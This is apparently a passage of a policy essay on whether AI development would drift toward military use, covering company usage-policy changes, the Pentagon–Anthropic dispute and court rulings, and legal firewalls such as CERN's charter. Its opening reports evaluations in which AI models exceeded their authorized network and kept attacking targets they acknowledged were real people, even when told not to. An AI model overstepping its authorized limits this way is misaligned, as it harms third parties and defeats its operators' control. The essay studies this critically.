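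The instructions also contributed. OpenAI points out that AISI had not told the agents in the July tests how they could use the open internet, and AISI lists this as a possible cause. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which it told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

Unclear instructions can't fully explain this behavior, however. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, re-created the July attack in a simulation. Partway through, they edited the model's notes to include evidence that its target was a real person outside the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section to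 the notes telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, the models said that attacking would cause harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They did not test this, which would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, the problem comes from gaps in safety training, and a model with no military training could have it too.

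The AISI results are also an argument for obedience. Astra and Mythos 5 went beyond what their operators had authorized, so a model that reliably obeyed commands, including the limits in them, would have behaved better. But a cyber unit might make models more likely to exceed their authorization if it rewarded them only for reaching the target and never penalized them for leaving the authorized network.

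### The missing experiment

There appears to be no public study that trains a frontier model on real military tasks and then measures its general behavior, though armed forces may have done such work in secret. The public studies of military fine-tuning are narrower in scope. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024), for example, examines whether fine-tuning can add Army knowledge to a model and how to confirm that it has. It followed an Army experiment in which a small model handled many documents well but struggled with Army jargon. EdgeRunner's work on military refusals concerns whether a model will answer soldiers, which is only one part of its behavior.

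A proper test would start from one model and make several copies that differ only in their further training.

| Copy | Further training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Baseline |
| Civilian | Civilian tasks of similar difficulty | Measures the effect of extra training in general |
| Military, with reasons | Military tasks with the order and its legal basis | Measures the effect of military work presented as legitimate |
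| Military, without reasons | The same tasks with no justification | Tests whether the stated reasons protect the model, as in the classroom control |

The experimenters would then test every copy on ordinary conversation, unlawful orders and long tasks with clear limits. If both military copies behaved worse than the civilian one, the military content would be a likely cause. If only the copy without reasons behaved worse, trainers would know to keep the reasons in.

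Such an experiment might need to be large. If the civilian copy breaks its limits in 1 percent of runs and a military copy in 2 percent, researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each copy for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. If the rates were 2 and 20 percent, about 50 runs of each would be enough. A small experiment could therefore easily miss a doubling from a low rate, though that doubling could matter a great deal in a system that millions of people use.

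A state AGI project would have the military data, computing power and model needed to run this experiment. It could also classify the results, so civilians who used the same model would not learn how the military training had affected it.

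## Military work at private AI companies

Premise 6 of the critics' argument is that some available alternative would drift less than a defense-led program. The most obvious alternative is the present arrangement, in which private companies build frontier models and choose their own customers. At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all had rules against weapons or military work, and by February 2025 all four had loosened them.

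### Four policies in thirteen months

Google adopted its rule because its staff protested. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive opposing Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote, as quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), which misdates the letter to 2019. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons. The Pentagon continued the program with other contractors, including Palantir.

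| Company | Earlier rule | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | January 2024: dropped the military ban, but still forbade customers to develop or use weapons |
| Anthropic | No weapons, domestic surveillance or malicious cyber operations | June 2024: began making exceptions by contract for selected government agencies |
| Meta | No "military, warfare" uses of its Llama models | November 2024: exempted American defense agencies and their contractors |
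| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: removed both pledges |

OpenAI gave the least notice of its policy change. It presented the new policy as a clearer version of the old one, and two days later The Intercept noticed that the ban on military use was gone. OpenAI then explained that it was already working with the Pentagon's research agency on cybersecurity tools, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. That December it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against hostile drones.

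Google was more open about its reasons. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security". Meta acted days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built ChatBIT on Llama. Because Llama's weights were public, Meta's ban on military use had stopped only people who chose to follow it.

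Anthropic's exceptions first covered foreign intelligence analysis. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had also made Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, which it advertised as refusing less often when handling classified material.

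In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These were small sums for companies of this size. OpenAI was earning about $10 billion a year, so its agreement could have added at most 2 percent to a year's revenue. The military share of revenue, the simplest sign of drift, had therefore barely changed. The companies' usage rules had changed a lot, and Claude Gov shows that military customers were starting to influence post-training as well.

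Only OpenAI's change comes close to mission drift in the strict sense, because the other three companies announced theirs. Private ownership did not keep the companies out of military work, because they wanted the customers and because officials and investors increasingly treated AI as a contest with China.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

In the fall of 2025 the Department of War wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for staff. It asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and make the model available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

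Amodei defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. On weapons, he thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. An agency can lawfully buy a great deal of data about Americans, and a model can combine it into detailed profiles far faster than human analysts.

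Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it could not enforce either limit by technical means and had to rely on the department's contractual promises. The limits also allowed a wide range of military operations. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relays an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the model's use in an operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object.

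After his January order requiring "any lawful use" terms, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to the country and the second that it is essential.

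Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

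Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the contract's $200 million ceiling. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

### What other companies accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement covering the department's classified networks. OpenAI agreed to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes" and published its own limits, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and on using its models to direct autonomous weapons. Within days, after criticism, it added wording on surveillance of Americans.

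The contract language OpenAI has released forbids its model from independently controlling autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted a limit that applied regardless of policy. The difference matters because Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in June. OpenAI maintains that its contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, so a looser directive would not apply. Outsiders cannot fully check this because OpenAI has released only extracts. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater", but his company was a competitor that had just lost the business.

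OpenAI also kept control of the filters around its model and involved its own security-cleared staff. This could be a stronger check than Anthropic's wording because a supplier that runs the filters can see some breaches, but only while the model stays in a cloud system that the supplier helps operate.

xAI had already accepted the lawful-use standard. In April the press reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose" for classified work, with a statement that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. According to those reports, Google gained no right to veto lawful operations. In eight years it had gone from abandoning Maven under pressure from its staff to accepting nearly the terms that Anthropic refused.

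### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued twice on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March while she heard the case. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

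| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Other measures | Also struck down Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott | Did not consider them |

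Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. The government's justification rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a battle. But undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests every new version first. Lin added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

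The D.C. Circuit judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's ruling, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They were applying a broader law, which they read as depending "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority's central step, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, was to hold that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product, even if the motive is good.

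The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter models already in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply new versions. The judges also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

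The majority's reading reaches well beyond contract terms, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and the department could use the same reasoning against any of them. That gives vendors a reason to remove refusals before the Pentagon asks. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former senior security officials told the court in October that no company could promise safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also accused the Pentagon of finding reasons for its decision only after making it.

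Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for the department. It cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers, and the rest of the government may buy Claude.

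### The government's argument

The strongest argument for the Pentagon's position is that civilian control of the armed forces should limit vendors as well as their models. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of war, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of an AI company. Amodei accepted part of this argument in his statement of 26 February, agreeing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

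A general-purpose model also creates more dependence than most military supplies. A shell maker can't influence how an army uses its shells after delivery, but staff who plan around one model depend on its maker for every later version and cannot inspect the weights to see what the maker has changed. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

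In a declaration to Lin's court, Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that officers would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. No commander could do that under attack. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions, and the company may have offered exceptions as a concession, but the example shows how a company's limit could matter in combat. If suppliers each set their own limits, officers would also need to know several sets of rules.

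Michael has also described the disagreement more broadly than the court record does. He said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan account. That may describe the company's older terms. By the end of the talks, it was still refusing to allow two uses.

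The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon's refusal to buy on Anthropic's terms, but not forcing a company to sell or ruining its other business when it refuses. Elected officials keep control over military operations if they simply buy from someone else, as they did within hours. The argument is weakest on surveillance of Americans, because the people at risk are the voters whose control it is meant to protect. Amodei complained that Congress had not yet considered what AI makes possible. A vendor's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, but it at least brings the question to the public's attention.

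### How much one refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the uses the company objected to, because other suppliers were available. To see why competition has this effect, suppose each company would independently refuse a particular kind of military work with 20 percent probability.

| | One developer | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one refuses | 20% | 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% |
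| All refuse, so the work does not happen | 20% | 0.2⁴ = 0.16% |

With four developers, an objection from at least one is about three times as likely as with a single developer, and the military is 125 times less likely to end up without a supplier. Real companies don't decide independently, because each knows what happened to Anthropic and that a rival will take the contract. This probably makes refusals rarer than the figures in the first row imply.

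The public learned a great deal because a company could refuse and go to court. The lawsuit revealed Michael's memorandum, the emails and Hegseth's ultimatum. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. Retired military officers and 149 former judges also filed in its support. Anthropic could afford the lawsuit. When it listed its shares on 19 November, it raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The German rocket engineers, who had no customers outside the Army, had nothing comparable.

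Private companies therefore drifted toward military work too, and neither the market nor the dispute stopped them. Their advantage over a state program is that some of the drift happened in public and one company could stop partway. That advantage depends on courts and on companies having enough civilian revenue to risk angering a government, and it would shrink if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands.

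### Whether anyone in a state program could refuse

Unlike Amodei, the director of a state-owned program would work for the president, who could replace a director who declined an order. An executive agency also can't normally sue the president over a policy it dislikes. If Trump had wanted Claude for domestic surveillance and the government had owned the weights, the disagreement might have been settled without the public hearing about it.

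The staff could object, but with less protection than Anthropic had. Lin explained in the order that the government may restrict its employees' speech more than the public's, because an employer needs to get its work done. Federal law protects most civil servants who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, but it excludes the NSA, the CIA and several other intelligence agencies. It also would not have covered Anthropic's objection, which was to uses that the Pentagon considered lawful. Federal employees may not strike, and a researcher who lost a security clearance would lose the job and be unlikely to win it back in court. Staff could still resign, as Joseph Rotblat did from Los Alamos, but those who had seen secrets could not explain in detail why they had left.

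Inspectors general, the internal investigators of federal agencies, can access secret files and must report serious problems to Congress. They look for waste, fraud and illegality, so a lawful shift toward weapons work might give them nothing to report. They cannot halt a program. The secretary of defense can block some investigations on national security grounds, but Congress must be told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

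If the program were run as a joint venture, as Aschenbrenner expects, companies would again have a role. A partner could threaten to leave, but its departure might change little. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford during the Second World War. When it withdrew in 1946, General Electric took over, and the reactors kept making plutonium for bombs.

Congress is the strongest candidate for a check on this work because, unlike Anthropic, it can stop the work everywhere in government at once. In 2003 it cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program meant to search enormous collections of personal records for signs of terrorism, after journalists exposed the program and members of both parties objected. But secrecy weakens this check. Congress allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence under a classified part of the budget, and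 three years later reporters found that several of the projects had moved to intelligence agencies under new names.

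## Legal and organizational firewalls

Congress can stop a program after it has gone wrong, as it did with Total Information Awareness, but it can also try to set a program's purpose in advance. A firewall is a legal or organizational barrier meant to keep military purposes out of a civilian program. If firewalls work, a civilian state program, as well as private companies, could be the alternative that premise 6 requires. Governments and universities have tried several kinds of firewall since the 1950s.

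### The Space Act of 1958

The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1958), reprinted by NASA, created the agency and divided American space work between it and the Department of Defense. NASA, a civilian agency, directs everything except activities "peculiar to or primarily associated with the development of weapons systems, military operations" or national defense, which the Department of Defense directs. The president settles doubtful cases, which are common because technologies such as weather satellites serve both civilian and military users.

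Congress also left openings in the barrier between NASA and the military. One of the law's objectives is to give defense agencies any discoveries "that have military value or significance", and military officers may work at NASA on loan. The law set up a liaison committee with equal numbers from NASA and the Defense Department, and either NASA's head or the defense secretary could take a dispute to the president. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act had given a formal right of appeal only to the military.

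The division has mostly held. It remains in the U.S. Code (2021), and NASA has never run a weapons program of its own. But in May 1960, after a Soviet missile brought down a CIA spy plane, NASA falsely announced that one of its weather research aircraft was missing and that the pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen. The Soviets exposed the story by revealing that they had the pilot. The Air Force later influenced the Shuttle legally, because the act did not bar NASA from accepting a customer's requirements.

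The act also set no limit on military space work, and in 1982 the Pentagon's space budget overtook NASA's.

### CERN's bar on military work

In 1953, twelve European states signed the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, the treaty for CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its wording is stricter than the Space Act's. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available.

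Other provisions of CERN's convention support its clause against military work. The staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government". Each member state has one vote, and contributions depend on national income, so no single funder can take control. An amendment needs the written acceptance of every member, and CERN now has 25. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of accepting a change, the chance of all accepting would be 0.9^25, or about 7 percent. Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list (2025), carries the convention with the military clause unchanged.

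The clause has held for about seventy years, but particle physics made it easier to keep. High-energy particle collisions have had little military use, and Britain and France built their nuclear weapons in national laboratories, so no member had to give up a weapon to comply.

CERN's duty to publish would be the hardest of its rules for an AGI project to copy. Publication reinforces CERN's ban on military work, because weapons work is hard to hide in a laboratory that publishes everything. An AGI project that published its model weights would make them available to every army in the world, so it would have to forbid military work without the openness that lets outsiders check CERN.

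### The Mansfield Amendment and American AI

In 1969 Congress tried to separate science from the military with the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the Pentagon to fund only research with "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Civilian agencies were supposed to support the rest. Physics Today reported that many campus researchers welcomed the prospect of less military influence. Others worried that they would have to defend their work to militant students if they called it militarily relevant.

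Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, to check what happened. The figures below come from its report, *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970). ARPA, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, was the main funder of American AI research.

| Agency | Research projects reviewed | Disqualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
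| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |

The disqualified projects accounted for about 2 percent of that year's basic research money. One was a study of migrating swans, which the Air Force had funded to prevent collisions with aircraft. Another was a 14-year Navy project on tooth decay.

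The Pentagon had given reviewers no common test, and they often overruled one another. In the Navy's general physics program, the first reviewers rejected 5 of 200 projects and their superiors rejected 47. In Air Force astronomy, a special committee rejected 88 projects and a senior official reinstated 73. Officials told the auditors that nearly any project could count as relevant if its managers used the right phrases.

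The amendment still changed AI research. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), ARPA's money for the main university centers hardly fell, but its managers now had to justify AI programs by their immediate usefulness to the military, and they asked researchers for more interim reports and more tangible results. The amendment was only one cause. AI had also recently acquired its own budget line, which invited closer scrutiny, and a skeptical British report in 1973 led the Pentagon to review the field.

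In 1983 DARPA, formerly ARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Program, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. Its three target applications were an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle-management system for the Navy. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the applied share rose from 58 to 69 percent. Agencies outside the Pentagon increased their spending on basic AI research from $12 million to $35 million, but that was only 13 percent of the 1988 total.

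The amendment removed few projects from the defense budget and probably pushed some of the remaining ones toward weapons. It might have worked better if Congress had moved much more of the money to civilian agencies at the same time. GAO noted that the National Science Foundation had asked for a larger budget to take over some of the dropped work.

Congress loosened the test the next year. The U.S. Code (2011) requires only that the research have, in the opinion of the secretary of defense, "a potential relationship to a military function ...". Under the U.S. Code (2021), research can qualify if it is "of potential interest to the Department of Defense".

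### German universities and European research money

About 70 German universities have adopted civil clauses, which commit them to research for peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen's academic senate passed an early one in 1986, rejecting "any participation in science and research with military uses or aims" (in translation). In a 2011 dispute over a professorship funded by a satellite company that also had military customers, the university accepted the money and reaffirmed the clause.

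Universities enforce their own civil clauses, which vary in scope. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, formed in 2009 by the merger of a university and a national research center, has a peaceful-purposes rule that covers only the work of the former center, so researchers on the university side can take military contracts. State legislatures can also override the clauses. North Rhine-Westphalia dropped its statewide requirement in 2019, and in 2024 Bavaria banned civil clauses and told universities to cooperate with the armed forces when national security requires it.

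The European Union has a similar rule for research money. Projects under Horizon Europe, its research program for 2021 to 2027, must have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The European Commission applies the rule to a project's aim, so researchers may develop something an army could also use. A separate European Defence Fund pays for military research. It has about €8 billion for the same years, while Horizon Europe has roughly €95 billion.

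Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Commission has tried to loosen the rule. In January 2024 it asked for views on dropping the word "exclusive" in parts of the program. In April 2025 it proposed letting the European Innovation Council, which finances start-ups, support dual-use and defense products. In July it proposed opening the next research program, which starts in 2028, to dual-use work. These were public proposals that legislators could reject, so loosening the rule this way would not be mission drift.

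American science agencies face similar pressure. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, says that not losing to China should be "the top national mission for federal research funding". Supporters of a civilian AGI program would probably have to answer that argument every time Congress debated its budget.

### A board that can block training

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed design for a safer American project. In it, Congress would empower a civilian-led board of technical experts to forbid the training of a model at a new level of computing power. Technical teams would also need the board's approval before post-training, before using a new model inside the project, and before giving a model access to more data or systems. Each time, they would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for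 a particular use, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

Hastings-Woodhouse would, as far as possible, keep the board out of decisions about "how to use AI capabilities for strategic purposes" to prevent the board from becoming too powerful. A model built for cyberattack could therefore pass every check if it reliably stayed under its operators' control. She concedes that safety and strategy overlap, because fear of a rival could lead the board to accept more risk.

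Civilian leadership would not guarantee a civilian purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Interim Committee of 1945 as a precedent for civilian-led oversight. That committee advised President Truman to use the atomic bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

The board could do more against drift if Congress also asked it to decide whether each training run served the program's civilian purpose. It would then need to see military contracts and technical requirements as well as safety tests. This would give it some of the strategic power that Hastings-Woodhouse wants to withhold from it.

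She also proposes a special inspector general with technical expertise, like the one Congress created for reconstruction in Afghanistan. Her dissent procedure follows that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, hears the complaint. Employees could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. Both measures mainly address safety, but Congress could extend them to complaints that managers had abandoned the program's purpose. Whether existing law protects people who use such channels is untested.

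### Weights divided among several countries

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft treaty modeled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental body founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and would stop anyone else in their territory from training the largest models without permission.

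The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder one part, possibly by a method called Shamir's secret sharing. To require *k* custodians to unlock a secret number *s*, the project chooses random numbers *a* and forms a polynomial:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Each custodian gets the value at a different *x*. Suppose two custodians must agree and the secret is 7. With a random slope of 3, the first three custodians get 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points fix the line, which gives 7 when *x* is zero. A single point fits a line through every possible secret, so it reveals nothing. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.)

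This protects stored copies, but a computer needs the weights in usable form to run the model. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, where the government could seize a running copy. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centers. In a footnote, the writer doubts that the United States would accept this and suggests that each founder could instead control a share of the chips.

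Under the proposed voting rules, the United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, enough to win ordinary votes alone. The other founders would share 15 percent, countries in good standing would get 10 percent, and other members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The summary of the proposal also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty omits that condition. Without it, the United States could make major decisions alone at the start if unsold shares carried no votes, because it would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent.

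The treaty has no general ban on military work. It would forbid the project from training an AI system to be loyal to one country or person, and would commit the project not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Choosing when to deploy a model counts as a major decision, so a first military deployment would probably need a supermajority. Later uses might be treated as ordinary business. The writer calls the note a work in progress and has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing the note.

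### The proposals of 2026

If Kim's public company resembled the Tennessee Valley Authority closely enough, it would have a protection that government departments lack. The TVA funds itself by selling electricity, so no other agency can direct it by offering money. But the president appoints its directors, and in 2025 Trump dismissed enough of them to leave the board without a quorum. Confiscating the AI companies, as Ackerman proposes, would not separate them from the security agencies, because the government that runs those agencies would own the companies.

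Leicht's joint project for middle powers would be closer to CERN because several governments would fund it. Amodei's proposed regulator could block dangerous models, but that power is not a ban on military customers.

### Published rules, budget bars and inspectors

A program could publish the rules it trains its models to follow, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for their public models. Outsiders could then test a model against the rules and notice when officials changed them. This would work only if the program had to publish rules for every version, because a developer can easily make a separate version that refuses less, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

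Congress could also forbid a civilian AGI program to spend money on weapons, but the wording would matter. Since 1996 Congress has barred the health department from funding research that destroys human embryos. In 1999 the department's lawyers decided that it could still fund work on stem cells if somebody else had paid to destroy the embryos, and a federal appeals court accepted that reading in 2011. A ban on using an AGI program's money for weapons could likewise leave the Pentagon free to take the finished model and retrain it with its own money, so Congress would also have to restrict transfers of the weights.

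A limit on the military share of computing would have a similar weakness, because retraining takes so little computing that even a 5 percent limit might allow a complete military version of the model.

Inspectors could check what a budget report leaves out, such as training records, training data and access lists, but they would find it hard to judge a model's purpose from its weights alone. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest making military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones, in a paper in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to rich markets. Distinct hardware looks the most promising, since anyone who holds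 the weights can probably remove a watermark by retraining the model.

Inspectors also need a clear definition of what they are looking for. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s on condition that India use it for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in a 1974 nuclear test and called the test a peaceful explosion.

### The designs against four kinds of drift

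In the cases so far, missions have shifted in four main ways: through a patron's funding, through combining two missions in one organization, through a customer's technical requirements, and through decisions about whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret for government use. The table gives a judgment of how much each firewall design would help.

| Design | Military patron | Two missions in one body | Customer's requirements | Software flaws |
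|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board limited to safety | Little help | Little help | Blocks unsafe requests only | Little help |
| Divided custody of weights | Patron can't take the model away | Weapons staff need the custodians' consent | Hinders a separate military version | Little help, since finding flaws needs only access |
| Published rules for every version | Little help | Shows if the versions differ | Strong on refusals, weak on other requests | Could require reports to software makers |
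| Budget bar | Strong if Congress replaces the money | Caps weapons work if it covers computing | Weak if the customer pays | Weak, since the same search serves attack and defense |
| Outside inspectors | Can trace the money | Can see how staff divide their time | Can read contracts | Can count the flaws withheld |
| CERN-style charter | Strong with many funders | Strong | Strong | Strong if publication includes flaws |

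Software flaws are the hardest case. Inspectors would help most there, since they could check what officials did with each flaw. A duty to publish would also work if software makers were told first, so they could fix a flaw before attackers learned of it.

The board performs worst on these tests, but it was designed for a different danger, losing control of AGI, and would be valuable to anyone worried about that, including military officers. Divided custody and a budget bar work well together because divided custody covers the finished model and the budget bar covers the work that produces it. A CERN-style charter has the best record, but that record comes from research that armies did not want.

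Separating the missions would reduce internal conflicts, though governments have been reluctant to do it. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1974 breakup left weapons and civilian research together, and the NSA kept its defensive arm despite advice to split it off.

### Repeal, secrecy and emergencies

Congress can repeal any statute. The Mansfield test lasted about a year in its original form, while the Space Act's division has lasted since 1958, probably in part because it gave both sides something and the Pentagon never needed to break it. An AGI statute would come under more pressure because the armed forces would want what the civilian agency had built.

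A treaty is harder to change, and a CERN-style amendment rule protects its text, but a member can still leave. The United States could withdraw from Forethought's proposed project and keep the data centers on its territory, which would hold half of the project's computing power.

Secrecy makes breaches hard to notice. The Space Act excludes classified information from the president's reports to Congress on space activities, unless the president has allowed its release. NASA's false story about the spy plane lasted only a few days because the Soviets had the wreckage and the pilot, but retraining an AI model leaves no such physical evidence. Inspectors with security clearances could look for signs of retraining, but they couldn't tell the public what they found, so their reports would have to reach members of Congress willing to act.

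The president's powers also limit how well a legal firewall can work. Under the Space Act, the president decides whether NASA or the Pentagon is responsible for an activity, so moving one to the Pentagon would not require an emergency. Congress could write a stricter law for AGI, and courts might enforce it. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. But the steel companies could sue because the government had seized their property. Members of Congress can seldom sue over a president's conduct, and an AGI project's staff might struggle to show that a change of purpose had harmed them.

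The president could also replace the people who enforce the rules. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may be the closest model for her board, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the commission's five members, Christopher Hanson. A president who wanted to redirect an AGI project might start by dismissing members of its board, and a court could take months or years to decide whether the dismissals were lawful. By then the project could have trained the models he wanted.

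### If the military builds its own

A strict firewall might lead the armed forces to build their own AGI. The Pentagon built a large space program alongside NASA, and the European Union created a defense fund alongside its civilian one. A separate military project could be worse for safety than a shared one because there would be two sets of weights to steal and the two projects might race each other. The military project would also lack the civilian scientists who could have noticed a dangerous model.

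These are serious drawbacks, but a separate program would have to ask Congress for its own money and chips, so legislators would know they were funding military AGI. The civilian program would keep its purpose, as NASA did. A shared program would not necessarily restrain the military either, since the civilian members of the Atomic Energy Commission could not prevent the hydrogen bomb. The objection is strongest if the military could build its own AGI cheaply, for instance by retraining a company's open-weight model.

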